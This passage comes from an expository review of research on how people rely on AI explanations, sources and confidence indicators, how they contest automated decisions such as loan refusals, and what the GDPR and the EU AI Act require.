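| Missing step | 39% | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69% | 2.33 |
| Made-up detail | 66% | 2.22 |

People who missed an error trusted the system almost as much as those who had read sound reasoning. Missing steps were the hardest errors to spot, and also the most common when Park and colleagues examined the reasoning of six models. Some readers may have thought the missing step too obvious to mention. A simpler explanation is that readers can find a contradiction on the page and compare a made-up detail with the picture, but they have to think of a missing step themselves.

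A second AI system does not reliably guard against this. When the researchers had a model check the same pieces of reasoning five times, it identified contradictions every time but missing steps only 28% of the time. Asking specifically about missing steps helped a lot but also produced more false alarms.

The researchers also varied the tone. Readers reported errors in 47% of cases when the wording was neutral and 41% when it included phrases like "without doubt". Average trust was 2.70 for both tones. All participants were asked directly whether the reasoning contained an error. Chatbot users are rarely asked this, so they probably notice fewer errors.

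Suppose the tenant's chatbot correctly quotes a clause requiring two months' notice but leaves out the next clause, which reduces the notice to one month after the first year. The explanation would look sound, and the tenant could find the omission only by reading the lease.

### Explanations compared with sources

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest comparison of explanations and sources. The researchers gave 308 people eight yes-or-no questions about obscure facts, along with answers from a fictional AI called Theta. Half of the answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, three links to real and relevant web pages, both, or neither.

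| Shown with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67% | 78% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% |
| Both | 80% | 77% |

(People agreed with wrong answers so often because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong.)

Explanations increased people's agreement with the chatbot's answers, whether those answers were right or wrong. Fewer people also wanted to ask a follow-up question when they saw an explanation. For right answers without sources, the share fell from 71% to 28%. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones.

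Some explanations contained contradictions that revealed the error. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its population figures, 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, put the share at roughly half. People agreed with the wrong answer 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% of the time when it was consistent. Only three explanations had contradictions, and the researchers hadn't planted them, so those questions may have differed in other ways. But the result fits what Park and colleagues found.

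The contradictory explanation and the source both gave people something to check the answer against. Checking the explanation took only simple arithmetic, and the source was an independent page they could read. A fluent, consistent explanation of a wrong answer offers no such check, and mainly makes the answer sound reasoned. Fok and Weld make essentially the same point about verification.

This doesn't explain why the full traces in Palod and colleagues' experiment made people better at recognising right answers, even though the participants supposedly couldn't verify the answers. They may have been able to follow some of the steps, since they had studied the subjects at school. A trace may let people check parts of an answer that they couldn't have produced themselves.

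### Links that nobody opens

Sources also help less than one would hope. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. Those who did were more accurate, but when Theta was wrong, they still gave the right answer only 37% of the time, compared with 24% when people left the links closed. Some may have opened a page without finding the relevant sentence. People who open links may also be more careful in general, so the links may explain only part of the difference in accuracy.

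When people saw links but didn't open any, they did slightly better on wrong answers than people who saw no links (24% versus 20%). This difference could be due to chance. If it is real, something other than checking must explain it, such as the links reminding people that they could check the answer.

Chatbot users often click few of the links they are given. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026), 12 students assessed the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. They used ChatGPT's links the most, but clicked them only about 12% of the time. Their satisfaction ratings were mostly above 4 out of 5, even for some chatbots with poor references. The sample is tiny and the chatbots date from mid-2025, but students asked to judge accuracy had more reason to click than most users do.

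Links can make an answer more convincing even when users don't open them. For *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (2025), Ding, Facciani and colleagues ran a 2024 experiment in which 303 people asked a chatbot anything they liked. Some answers had no links, some had links that a search engine found after the answer was written, and some had random links taken from other people's questions. Even random links raised trust, though relevant links raised it more, and one link raised it as much as five.

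People checked the links for under 10% of the answers that had them, and "checking" meant only holding the mouse over a link to see its address. When they did check random links, they trusted the answer no more than one without links. So the sources did some good when people looked at them and some harm when they didn't. (The experiment can't show whether checking lowered trust or whether distrustful people checked more.)

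Relevant sources may not solve the problem either. *Trust Me on This* (2026) showed people pairs of answers like those chatbots build from retrieved documents. One answer in each pair was objectively better, but people did not always trust it more.

### Putting the evidence beside the answer

People are much more willing to read evidence if they don't have to leave the page. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* includes a fact-checking experiment that put two documents in the same window as the AI's verdict. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) describe the experiment in full in *Show me the evidence*. Of the 208 participants, 64% opened both documents for all eight claims, and only three never opened any.

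Participants had five minutes per claim to decide whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research. One group saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain, and a third saw only the verdict and a certainty percentage. The kind of explanation made no significant difference to how often people used the verdict. Overall, participants used 73% of the correct verdicts and 36% of the incorrect ones.

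That result is far better than the one in Kim and colleagues' experiment, but the two aren't really comparable. Warren and colleagues' participants could avoid a doubtful verdict by asking for more research, and didn't have to find the right answer. Every group also had access to the evidence, so the experiment can't show how much worse people would have done without it. It does suggest that explanations need not increase overreliance when the evidence is easy to access.

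However, people were less likely to open all the evidence when they had an explanation (55% to 57%) than when they didn't (83%). Many seem to have used the explanation as a summary and stopped there. This would be a sensible way to save time if the explanation were reliable, but an explanation could easily hide a missing step.

Even among people who read the evidence, some took the presence of statistics as a sign that a document was credible, although they couldn't tell where the numbers came from. The researchers had removed the names of the sources to avoid bias.

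### When checking takes too long

*PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does much of the matching for the user. It splits a chatbot's answer into separate claims and links each one to claims and evidence in the source documents. It also marks unsupported claims and lists relevant points the answer left out. This addresses the kind of error that readers in Park and colleagues' study found hardest to spot.

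The researchers tested PaperTrail with 26 scientists and engineers at NASA, who edited AI-written drafts about four papers on Mars missions. Each person did one task with PaperTrail and another with a more ordinary chatbot that linked sentences to passages in the papers. Average trust in the AI was 3.68 out of 7 with PaperTrail and 4.22 with the ordinary chatbot. But participants kept about as much of the draft with both tools. On a scale where 1 means no edits, the average was 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 with the ordinary chatbot, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

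Participants using PaperTrail could check claims and became more sceptical, but they didn't visibly change what they did. This seems to seriously challenge the idea that people make better decisions when they can check claims. One possible explanation is that checking took longer than the time they had. Participants had around 20 minutes per task, the system was slow, and they rated PaperTrail as harder to use than the ordinary version. One said, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint".

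The measure of reliance may also have missed improvements, because it counts how many words changed without checking whether the changes were right. A participant who used PaperTrail to find and correct one false figure in a 300-word draft would have scored almost the same as someone who changed nothing. To find out whether the system helps, researchers would need to plant known errors in the drafts and count how many people fix them.

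The tenant has an easier job than these scientists, whose four papers were 11 to 16 pages each. If the chatbot displayed both notice clauses next to its answer, the tenant could read them in under a minute. A link to the whole lease would provide the same evidence, but the tenant would have to know to look for a second clause.

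## Telling users how likely an answer is to be wrong

If the chatbot marked "two months" as doubtful, the tenant would have a good reason to open the lease. Many people want such a feature, and confidence indicators had one of the widest gaps in Smith and colleagues' survey. To provide one, a builder has to estimate how uncertain an answer is and show the estimate in a form people understand. People then have to act on it, ideally by checking the doubtful answers and accepting the others.

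### Estimating uncertainty

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, sort the methods of estimation into three groups. The first uses the probabilities that a model assigns to words as it writes. Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, combine them with this formula:

confidence = exp[ (1/n) × Σ log pᵢ ]

Here n is the number of words (or pieces of words) in the answer, and pᵢ is the probability of word i given everything before it. Suppose the model gave "two" a probability of 64% and "months" almost 100%. The formula gives √(0.64 × 1), or about 80%. Including "months" raises the figure above 64%, even though only "two" was in doubt.

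The second method is to ask the same question several times and count how many answers agree in meaning. If seven out of ten answers are "two months", the confidence is 70%. This takes about ten times as much computing, and a model that misreads the lease the same way every time will show 100% confidence.

The third method is to have the model state its confidence. This takes little effort and works with any chatbot, but a model writes "90% sure" the same way it writes any other text. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) cites research that found such statements less accurate than the model's internal probabilities.

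### Calibration and its limits

An estimate is well calibrated if the stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right. To check this, researchers sort answers into groups by confidence and calculate the *expected calibration error*:

calibration error = Σ (group's share of all answers) × |accuracy − stated confidence|

Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions. It states 90% confidence for 60 answers, of which 75% are right, and 60% confidence for the other 40, of which 55% are right. The calibration error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11, so the stated confidence is off by 11 percentage points on average. Here it is too high for both groups of answers, but the formula would give the same result if it were too low by the same amounts.

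Builders can correct the confidence levels without changing the model. One method, *Platt scaling*, converts each confidence level to odds, raises the odds to some power and multiplies them by a constant, choosing both numbers to fit past results. In this example, taking the square root of the odds reduces the calibration error to practically zero. Confidence of 90% means odds of 9 to 1, which become 3 to 1, or 75%. Confidence of 60% means odds of 1.5 to 1, which become about 1.2 to 1, or 55%.

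The user may be hardly better off, though. The chatbot got 67 of the 100 answers right, so it could also get a calibration error of zero by displaying "67%" beside every answer, which wouldn't help anyone tell which 33 were wrong.

A useful confidence score also has to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones, which researchers call *discrimination*. They measure it with the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. Random scores get 50%, and scores that always rank right answers above wrong ones get 100%. The chatbot in the example gets 61%. Platt scaling doesn't improve this, because it changes the scores but leaves the answers in the same order. After the correction, 15 wrong answers and 45 right ones still all show 75% confidence.

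### What people infer from an ordinary answer

Steyvers and colleagues compared how well models' internal probabilities distinguished right answers from wrong ones with how well people did so from the models' text alone. They had 122 people read answers with the models' usual explanations and estimate how likely each answer was to be right.

| Model and type of question | Discrimination of the model's probabilities | Discrimination of people's estimates |
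|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 75% | 59% |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 75% | 60% |
| GPT-4o mini, short answers | 78% | 59% |

Participants were only slightly better than chance at spotting wrong answers, and they generally overestimated the models' accuracy. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a subject did no better in it. The models are old now, and the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence. But the result shows that a builder can have useful information about uncertainty that never reaches the user.

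Another 179 people saw explanations that varied in length and in how sure they sounded. Longer explanations raised people's confidence but not their discrimination, which was 54% for long explanations and 57% for a bare statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]".

Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons why models sound too sure. First, companies train them partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to prefer long, detailed answers. Second, once a model has written an answer, the most likely continuation may be text that supports it.

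The researchers then looked only at cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, such as "I am not sure" for a low probability. In these cases, people's calibration and discrimination improved, but their final answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. Most participants knew little about the subjects. Across the multiple-choice experiments, people were right 33% of the time when they overruled the model, while the model's answers to those questions were right 39% of the time.

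A warning that an answer may be wrong is most useful to someone who has another way of finding the right one, such as a tenant who can check the lease.

### Hedged wording

People rely on an answer much less when it begins with a phrase that expresses doubt. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% with "I am certain it's".

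Yeh and colleagues developed a way to choose such phrases automatically. They had language models rate how confident various phrases sound, then stored the average and spread of each phrase's ratings. Their system corrects the confidence estimate with Platt scaling, looks up phrases that match it, and has a language model rewrite the answer using them. Since language models supplied the ratings, a builder would still need to check that people understand the phrases the same way.

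*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on hedging, in which 404 people answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most of them saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, and half of those answers were wrong. Everyone could use other sources. For two groups, half of the AI's answers began with a hedge.

| Version | Agreed with the AI | Right in the end | Used their own web search |
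|---|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 19.1% |
| AI with "I'm not sure, but..." | 74.8% | 72.8% | 27.0% |
| AI with "It's not clear, but..." | 77.6% | 67.9% | 23.2% |
| No AI | – | 74.2% | 92.9% |

First-person hedges significantly reduced agreement and raised accuracy. The impersonal ones had weaker effects that could be due to chance.

The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedge gave no clue about whether an answer was wrong. In the first-person group, people were about equally accurate on answers with a hedge (75.7%) and without one (73.6%). The hedges therefore seem to have made people more careful in general. That helped because the AI was wrong half the time. If it had been right 95% of the time, random hedges would mostly have made people doubt correct answers. People without the AI did at least as well as any other group, apparently because nearly all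 of them searched the web.

First-person hedging also has a commercial drawback. People's willingness to use the system averaged 2.91 out of 5 with first-person hedges and 3.25 without hedges. It averaged 3.36 with impersonal hedges, but these did less to prevent mistakes.

### Percentages, labels and words

An October 2026 study, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, compared several ways of displaying confidence in a much larger experiment. It showed each of 5,151 US adults a screenshot of one chatbot answer. The answer was about caring for a snake plant, a physics calculation or the dose of a blood-pressure drug, and it was either right or wrong. Beneath it, or in its wording, participants saw one of the following:

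- a label reading high or low confidence
- the same label in a more prominent speech bubble
- a percentage, either 85% or 30%
- icons representing sources
- source icons together with confident or hedged wording
- no indicator

The type of indicator made little difference. Labels led to slightly more trust than percentages, but people's ratings of an answer's accuracy did not clearly differ between formats. The level of confidence shown mattered a little more. People rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 out of 5 and low-confidence answers at 3.62, so even those who saw a low-confidence indicator tended to think the answer was more accurate than not.

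Once participants learned whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer affected their trust. This is a weak objection to indicators, since nobody needs an estimate after finding out the truth. The small effects before then are more of a concern. But each participant saw only one answer, and the researchers had assigned high and low confidence regardless of whether it was right. Participants therefore couldn't learn whether the indicator was worth heeding, though they might with a product they used every day.

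In interviews, eight chatbot users differed on what a confidence percentage meant. Some interpreted it as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was right or that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant that the chatbot had already checked: "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that". Some switched between meanings during the interview. A tenant who saw "85%" beside "two months" could therefore decide to check the lease or assume there was no need.

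Warren and colleagues suggest explaining what the number means and how the system calculated it. They also suggest that builders err towards low confidence, because users lose more trust over a confident wrong answer than over a hesitant right one. But builders who took this too far would mark nearly every answer as doubtful, which would be no more informative than showing "67%" on all of them.

### Marking the doubtful parts

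A single score for a long answer, such as a summary of a lease, can't show where the problem is. In May 2026, Villavicencio and colleagues tested whether more detail helps. They gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, half of them wrong. Participants could open links and search the web. There were four groups of 48 people:

- One saw no information about uncertainty.
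- One saw a bar with a single score for the whole answer.
- One saw a diagram of the claims behind the answer, with a score for each.
- One saw the answer with its uncertain words shaded red.

| Uncertainty display | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 52% | 66% |
| Whole answer | 77% | 55% | 62% |
| Each reasoning step | 82% | 52% | 65% |
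| Each word | 89% | 57% | 65% |

None of the displays significantly changed accuracy. Shading individual words raised overall agreement from 67% to 73%, perhaps because people took the unshaded words as confirmed. Word probabilities are also an imperfect guide to whether a statement is true. If a model could equally well have written "large" or "big", its choice may appear in red although nothing is wrong with it.

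People who saw the diagram of reasoning steps checked less. They opened links on 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the group without a display, and searched the web on 25%, compared with 34%. One participant explained that the tool seemed to summarise all the key information. People who saw the diagram were also less confident in their own answers.

Poor estimates may be partly to blame. Villavicencio and colleagues used ordinary methods to reflect current practice, and these often produce high confidence in wrong answers. No display can separate right from wrong answers if both get similar scores. The shading was also based on word probabilities, while the other two displays used the model's own statements, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the level of detail. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that more information about uncertainty will make people more careful.

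### How often models guess

A chatbot can also convey uncertainty by declining to answer. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall from the AI evaluation company Artificial Analysis, measures how often models guess instead. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't get right, including those it declined or answered only partly.

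Leading models differ widely on this measure. GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 59% in November at its maximum effort setting (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). In late October, the rates were 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026).

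The guessing rate covers only the questions a model doesn't know, so a rate of 59% doesn't mean that 59% of its answers are wrong. Suppose one model knows the answers to 80 out of 100 questions and guesses wrongly on 12 of the other 20. Another knows 40 and guesses wrongly on 6 of the other 60. Their guessing rates are 60% and 10%, but about 13% of the answers each one gives are wrong. The first model declines only 8 questions and the second declines 54, so many people would find the first more useful.

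Something similar may be true of Claude Fable 5.2, which has the highest accuracy on the test, at 79%, and a net score of 67. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, as the company's description suggests, the model got about 12% of the questions wrong, which means it guessed on more than half of those it didn't get right.

Users would struggle to learn any of this from the product, or from a product page that leaves out the model's typical mistakes, as Anthropic's page for Fable 5.2 does. Companies' own figures can also be confusing. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra gave a hallucination rate of 4.2% and that the company changed the figure the same day, explaining that it had made fixes so that the numbers reflected its best estimates. That month, Artificial Analysis (2026) put the same model's rate at 51%. The difference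 is far too large to be noise, so the two figures almost certainly measure different things, though both are called hallucination rates.

A user who found the right figure would also need to know which version and setting it applied to. GPT-6 Astra's rate was 51%, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate was 4% at medium effort and 11% at high effort, so a user who chose high effort to get better answers might also get more guesses.

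Users learn little from experience about how often a chatbot guesses, because a wrong guess looks just like a right answer until somebody checks it. They notice when a model declines to answer, and may conclude that it is less capable. They could test it with obscure questions about their own work or home town that they know the answers to. Ten questions that the model can't answer would probably be enough to tell a guessing rate of 4% from one of 59%, but not 50% from 59%. Many chatbots can search the web, though, so they may guess less often in normal use than in a test of recall.

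### General warnings

Most users get only a general notice that the chatbot can make mistakes. Villavicencio and colleagues note that such warnings are everywhere and that people still accept wrong answers without much thought. They also cite an experiment by Metzger and colleagues in which disclaimers about a model's limitations reduced excessive trust. A warning can therefore have some effect, but the experiment is weak evidence that the short notice under a chat window does.

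The notice also adds little to what most users already know. In a 2025 survey of 1,000 US chatbot users by Warren and colleagues, 81% said they had received false or inaccurate information from a chatbot in the previous 30 days. Some participants in Villavicencio and colleagues' study said they checked the medical answers because chatbots had misled them before. A general warning may be more useful to new users, who haven't had that experience.

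The notice is the same under every answer, so it can't help anyone decide which ones to check. It would be just as true of a model that guesses 4% of the time as of one that guesses 59% of the time. A more specific warning, such as that the chatbot often misses exceptions in long contracts, would give the tenant a reason to look for a second clause. The builder would have to test the chatbot on contracts before writing that warning.

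## Letting people contest and change a decision

A tenant who gets a warning about a chatbot's answer can check it against the lease, but someone refused a loan can't check whether they would have repaid it, so they need a way to change the outcome. Some researchers suspect that giving people information without a way to change the outcome harms them by frustrating them or giving them a false sense of control.

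### Information without control

In *No Explainability without Accountability* (2020), Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues varied explanation and control separately. They asked 180 people to imagine sorting their boss's email with a simple model that labelled each message as hockey or baseball. The model was correct about three-quarters of the time. Half the participants saw the three words that had most influenced each label. Some could give feedback, by correcting the label or naming the words the model should use. The table gives the share who agreed that using the model would frustrate them.

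| | No feedback | Correct the label | Name the words |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 50% | 27% | 23% |
| Explanation | 73% | 62% | 48% |

As the researchers had expected, people were most frustrated when they saw explanations but couldn't give feedback. But explanations raised frustration by at least 23 points whether or not people could correct the model. The effects of explanations and feedback seem to add together, and a test for an interaction between them was not significant. Participants' comments suggest that the highlighted words annoyed them mainly by revealing how poor the model was. In a second experiment with a model that was 94% accurate, neither explanations nor feedback significantly changed frustration.

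The evidence for a false sense of control is stronger. The researchers told participants that the model would use their feedback after the first 20 emails, but never updated it during the study. People who could give feedback on the weaker model still trusted it more, and 82% of them expected it to get an email right that it had previously got wrong, compared with 53% of those who had given no feedback. The feedback was good, and when the researchers applied it afterwards, accuracy rose from 76.5% to between 83% and 87%. But participants could not have known that, so a company could win the same trust by collecting feedback and never using it.

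Newer studies also tend to measure how people feel about control. *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita Semperena, Draws and colleagues, 2023) examined explanations, human oversight and the ability to contest a decision. According to *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025), people in the 2023 study thought a process was fairer if they could contest the decision, but human oversight had no clear effect. Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 people and found that their opinion of the person overseeing a system depended on who that person was, the type of model and where its data came from. To find out whether people actually have control, researchers would also need to count how many wrong decisions people get reversed.

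### Finding the smallest change that reverses a decision

A *counterfactual explanation* tells people what would have to be different for them to get another result. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed giving one with every automated decision. Their example is a person refused a loan with an income of £30,000 who would have got it with £45,000. To find such a change, a computer looks for altered data x′ that solve this problem:

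min over x′, max over λ: λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the applicant's real data, f(x′) is the score that the altered data would get, and y′ is the score they need. The first part is a penalty for missing the target, and the second, d, is a penalty for changing too much. The computer solves for x′, raises the weight λ and repeats until the new score is close enough to the target. Wachter and colleagues suggest measuring the size of the change like this:

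d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, measures how much input k typically varies from person to person. Dividing by it puts inputs measured in dollars and years on the same scale. The changes found with this formula tend to involve only one or two inputs, so they are easy to describe in a sentence.

Under the bank's original rules, our applicant has a score of 8 and needs 10. Suppose that the typical variation is $20,000 for income, $5,000 for debt and two years for time in the job:

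| Change | New score | Size of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Earn $5,000 more | 10 | 0.25 |
| Owe $2,500 less | 10 | 0.5 |
| Stay in the job one more year | 10 | 0.5 |

The computer would recommend earning more, although debt counted most against the applicant in the attribution chart, which compared them with the average person. If debts typically varied by $12,500 instead, the size of the second change would be 0.2 and the computer would recommend repaying debt. So which change is "smallest" depends on how other applicants vary, which is a poor guide to what this applicant would find easiest. Wachter and colleagues therefore recommend offering several options.

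People may understand a range, such as "any income of $50,000 or more", better than a single figure. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) compared single-value counterfactuals, ranges, scores for the importance of each input, and no explanation. Compared with no explanation, only ranges significantly improved both understanding of the model and the trust people showed in it. A bank could easily try ranges, though this result doesn't prove that they are better than single values.

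### When the advice fails

The smallest change that would alter a model's output may be impossible to make. Wachter and colleagues tested their method on a model that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam score. With a poorly chosen measure of distance, the method suggested changing one student's earlier grade average to 8.4 and another's to −1.6. A better measure of distance fixed this, and a builder can also rule out impossible values.

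Changes that are possible separately may still conflict. If our applicant earns $5,000 more by moving to another company, they go back to zero years in the job and their score drops to 4. They would need to earn $65,000 in the new job to qualify. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses this because it treats the inputs as independent. They suggest calculating changes in income and career together, but that requires knowing something about how one affects the other.

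Advice can also go out of date. The smallest change takes the applicant exactly to the cut-off. If they spend six months repaying $2,500 and the bank meanwhile raises the cut-off to 11, it will refuse them again. The bank could recommend a larger change, or promise to honour its advice for a fixed period.

The most serious problem is that the advice can leave an unfair rule in place. The explanations in the law school example showed that two black students would have had an average prediction if they had scored higher on the exam and been white. This revealed that the model treated them differently because of their race. But Wachter and colleagues warn that an explanation that doesn't mention race isn't evidence that race played no part. A builder who sensibly limits the advice to things people can change would remove race from every explanation, so the students would learn only that they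 needed a higher exam score, even though the model still used their race.

### Satisfying the model or challenging it

People can try to reverse a bank's refusal by changing their own circumstances, which researchers call *recourse*, or by contesting the decision. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) points out that recourse assumes the refusal was correct and helps the applicant qualify for approval, whereas contesting starts from the possibility that the bank was wrong.

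Suppose, as before, that the applicant has already repaid half of the debt on the bank's record and needs the bank to correct the figure. A counterfactual about debt might alert them to the mistake, and Wachter and colleagues hoped that people would use explanations to check their data. But if the counterfactual is about a higher income instead, the applicant may never think about the debt figure. They would prefer to see the record itself. For much the same reason, Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, consider counterfactuals an inefficient way to find errors in data or calculations.

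An explanation can also look wrong without giving the applicant a strong case. Freiesleben and colleagues imagine one which implies that asking for a larger loan would improve the chance of approval. That suggests the model makes mistakes about people similar to the applicant, but it may still be right about this one. They propose three better grounds for reversing a decision:

- The data about the person are wrong, and correct data would change the result.
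- Other models with equally good support would have decided differently.
- The model ignored evidence that would overturn the decision, such as, perhaps, a long record of paying a high rent on time.

All three appeal to the bank's own aim of lending to people who will repay. This matters because most disputes never reach court and depend on persuading the organisation. However, an applicant can't find out what other models would have decided unless the bank builds them and discloses the results, and the bank has little incentive to help people challenge its decisions.

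Huang and Grote suggest letting people test changes they choose on the model, up to a limited number of times. A rejected applicant who entered their true figures and got an approval would have good reason to suspect an error in the bank's record. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (2020) had already proposed letting users adjust a counterfactual and ask "What if?". This gives people control over the explanation, but they still have to know what to test. It is also a poor way to find discrimination. Wachter and colleagues think statistics on large numbers of decisions are more likely to uncover it.

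Some objections aren't about the applicant's own data. The applicant may think that a bank shouldn't count years in a job at all, since this penalises people who have just returned to work after caring for a child. In *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Yurrita (2023) argues that organisations should therefore also explain why they built a system and why they use it.

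A person with a strong case still needs someone to review it. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) says that people must know how to complain, and that an impartial reviewer must have guaranteed access to the records, work to a deadline and be able to offer a remedy. *Legally-Informed Explainable AI* (2025) adds that fear, a sense of obligation or a precarious income can lead people to accept a decision they could have challenged. A reviewer who checks a sample of refusals without waiting for complaints would help those people too.

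### The right to an explanation in EU law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on what this means. A phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet then gave her information suggesting that her credit was very good, and claimed that trade secrecy protected the rest.

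The Court held that a company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, clearly enough for the person to understand which of their data it used and how. Sending a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation isn't enough, because neither is a concise and intelligible explanation. The Court suggested it could be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

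That standard is practical, but it doesn't fit well with the Court's reasoning. The judges said the explanation is mainly meant to help people contest a decision, and counterfactuals are better suited to recourse. A separate part of the GDPR partly makes up for this by letting people see the data about them and check it for errors. Our applicant should therefore ask for the bank's figures as well as an explanation.

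A company can't refuse all disclosure by claiming a trade secret. It must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's and may order full or partial disclosure. This is a sensible compromise, because a judge can check a formula without showing it to the customer, but it can be slow. An Austrian court had found Dun & Bradstreet in breach in October 2019, more than five years before this judgement. The Court also ruled out an Austrian law that normally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret.

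Article 86 of the EU's AI Act creates another right, which also covers decisions that a person makes using an AI system's output:

| | GDPR, as interpreted in 2025 | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Fully automated ones with legal or similarly significant effects | Ones with such effects based on most listed high-risk systems, if the person considers their health, safety or rights harmed |
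| Who must explain | The organisation responsible for the data processing | The organisation using the AI system |
| What it must explain | The procedure and principles it applied | The AI system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| Right to contest | Yes, with human intervention, for decisions based on a contract or consent | Not in this article |
| Trade secrets | An authority or court weighs them in each case | No specific rule in this article |

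Article 86 has formally applied since August 2, 2026, the general date in the Act's amended timetable, *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. Article 86 isn't among the timetable's exceptions, but the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are. The law firm Cobalt gives December 2, 2027, as the new date for systems that assess creditworthiness. Until then, a bank could argue that it owes no explanation under Article 86 because its system isn't legally high-risk yet. The applicant would be safer relying on the GDPR for now.

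### Control over chatbots and agents

Chatbot users may also need to correct what a system has stored about them. Suppose the tenant's chatbot has stored that they moved in last month, when they have lived there for three years. It could keep telling them to give two months' notice, although one month is enough after the first year. The tenant needs to be able to see and change the stored date. If they correct the chatbot only in conversation, it should tell them whether it has saved the correction, since people readily assume that a system learns from its mistakes. In the EU, the right to check personal data covers profiles generated by a company, so it should also cover what a chatbot has inferred about a user.

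Being able to contest and change a decision matters more when an AI agent can act on it. In 2023, Liao and Wortman Vaughan described systems that could order groceries or book flights without anyone checking each step. A user might tell an agent to spend no more than $200, but the model has to interpret that instruction like any other text. The limit is more dependable if the payment software enforces it and the user can see what it is.

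Users also need to be able to review and undo what an agent has done. The tenant can delete a draft letter giving notice, but can't undo one the landlord has already received. A well-designed agent would therefore ask before sending the letter and show the relevant clauses beside it. Asking for approval of every small step would probably backfire, because people who rarely open a chatbot's links are unlikely to read 50 requests carefully.

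*Engaging with AI* (2025) argues that users' trust in a system depends partly on how much agency they have. But the email experiment is a reason not to judge these controls by how much users trust the system. A company could instead run a trial in which it plants a false memory or an unwanted action, and count how many users notice and correct it in time.

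## Mapping the gap inside a workplace

A control is of little use to people who find it too burdensome to use. In 2023, Ehsan and colleagues described a technology company whose sellers could overrule an AI system's recommended prices only by going through audits and escalations. Most sellers ignored the system instead.

The company had spent $5 million on the system, which the researchers call Kuro. A typical sale was worth between $500,000 and $2 million. Kuro was accurate and transparent by the usual standards, with 90% accuracy and a display of its confidence score and the three most important factors beside each price. But only 10% of the sellers used it, and only 2% of those found it useful, or about two sellers in every thousand.

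One of the researchers worked with the company for a year to find out why. This work led to a framework for mapping the sociotechnical gap in a particular workplace. Ehsan and colleagues compare the gap to a canyon, where people can choose a sensible place for a bridge if they know where the canyon is narrowest.

### Six things to find out

In a workshop, 28 staff, including engineers, product managers and executives, listed 19 topics that might matter. They agreed that this was too many to be practical and kept six, three technical and three social.

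| Part | What the team wants to learn | Questions to start with | Who takes part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Where the data came from and what anyone can learn from it | Why did someone collect it, over what period, and how recent is it? | Data scientists, analysts, database engineers |
| Model | What the model can and can't do | What is it for, and how did its builders test it? | Data scientists, operations engineers, product managers |
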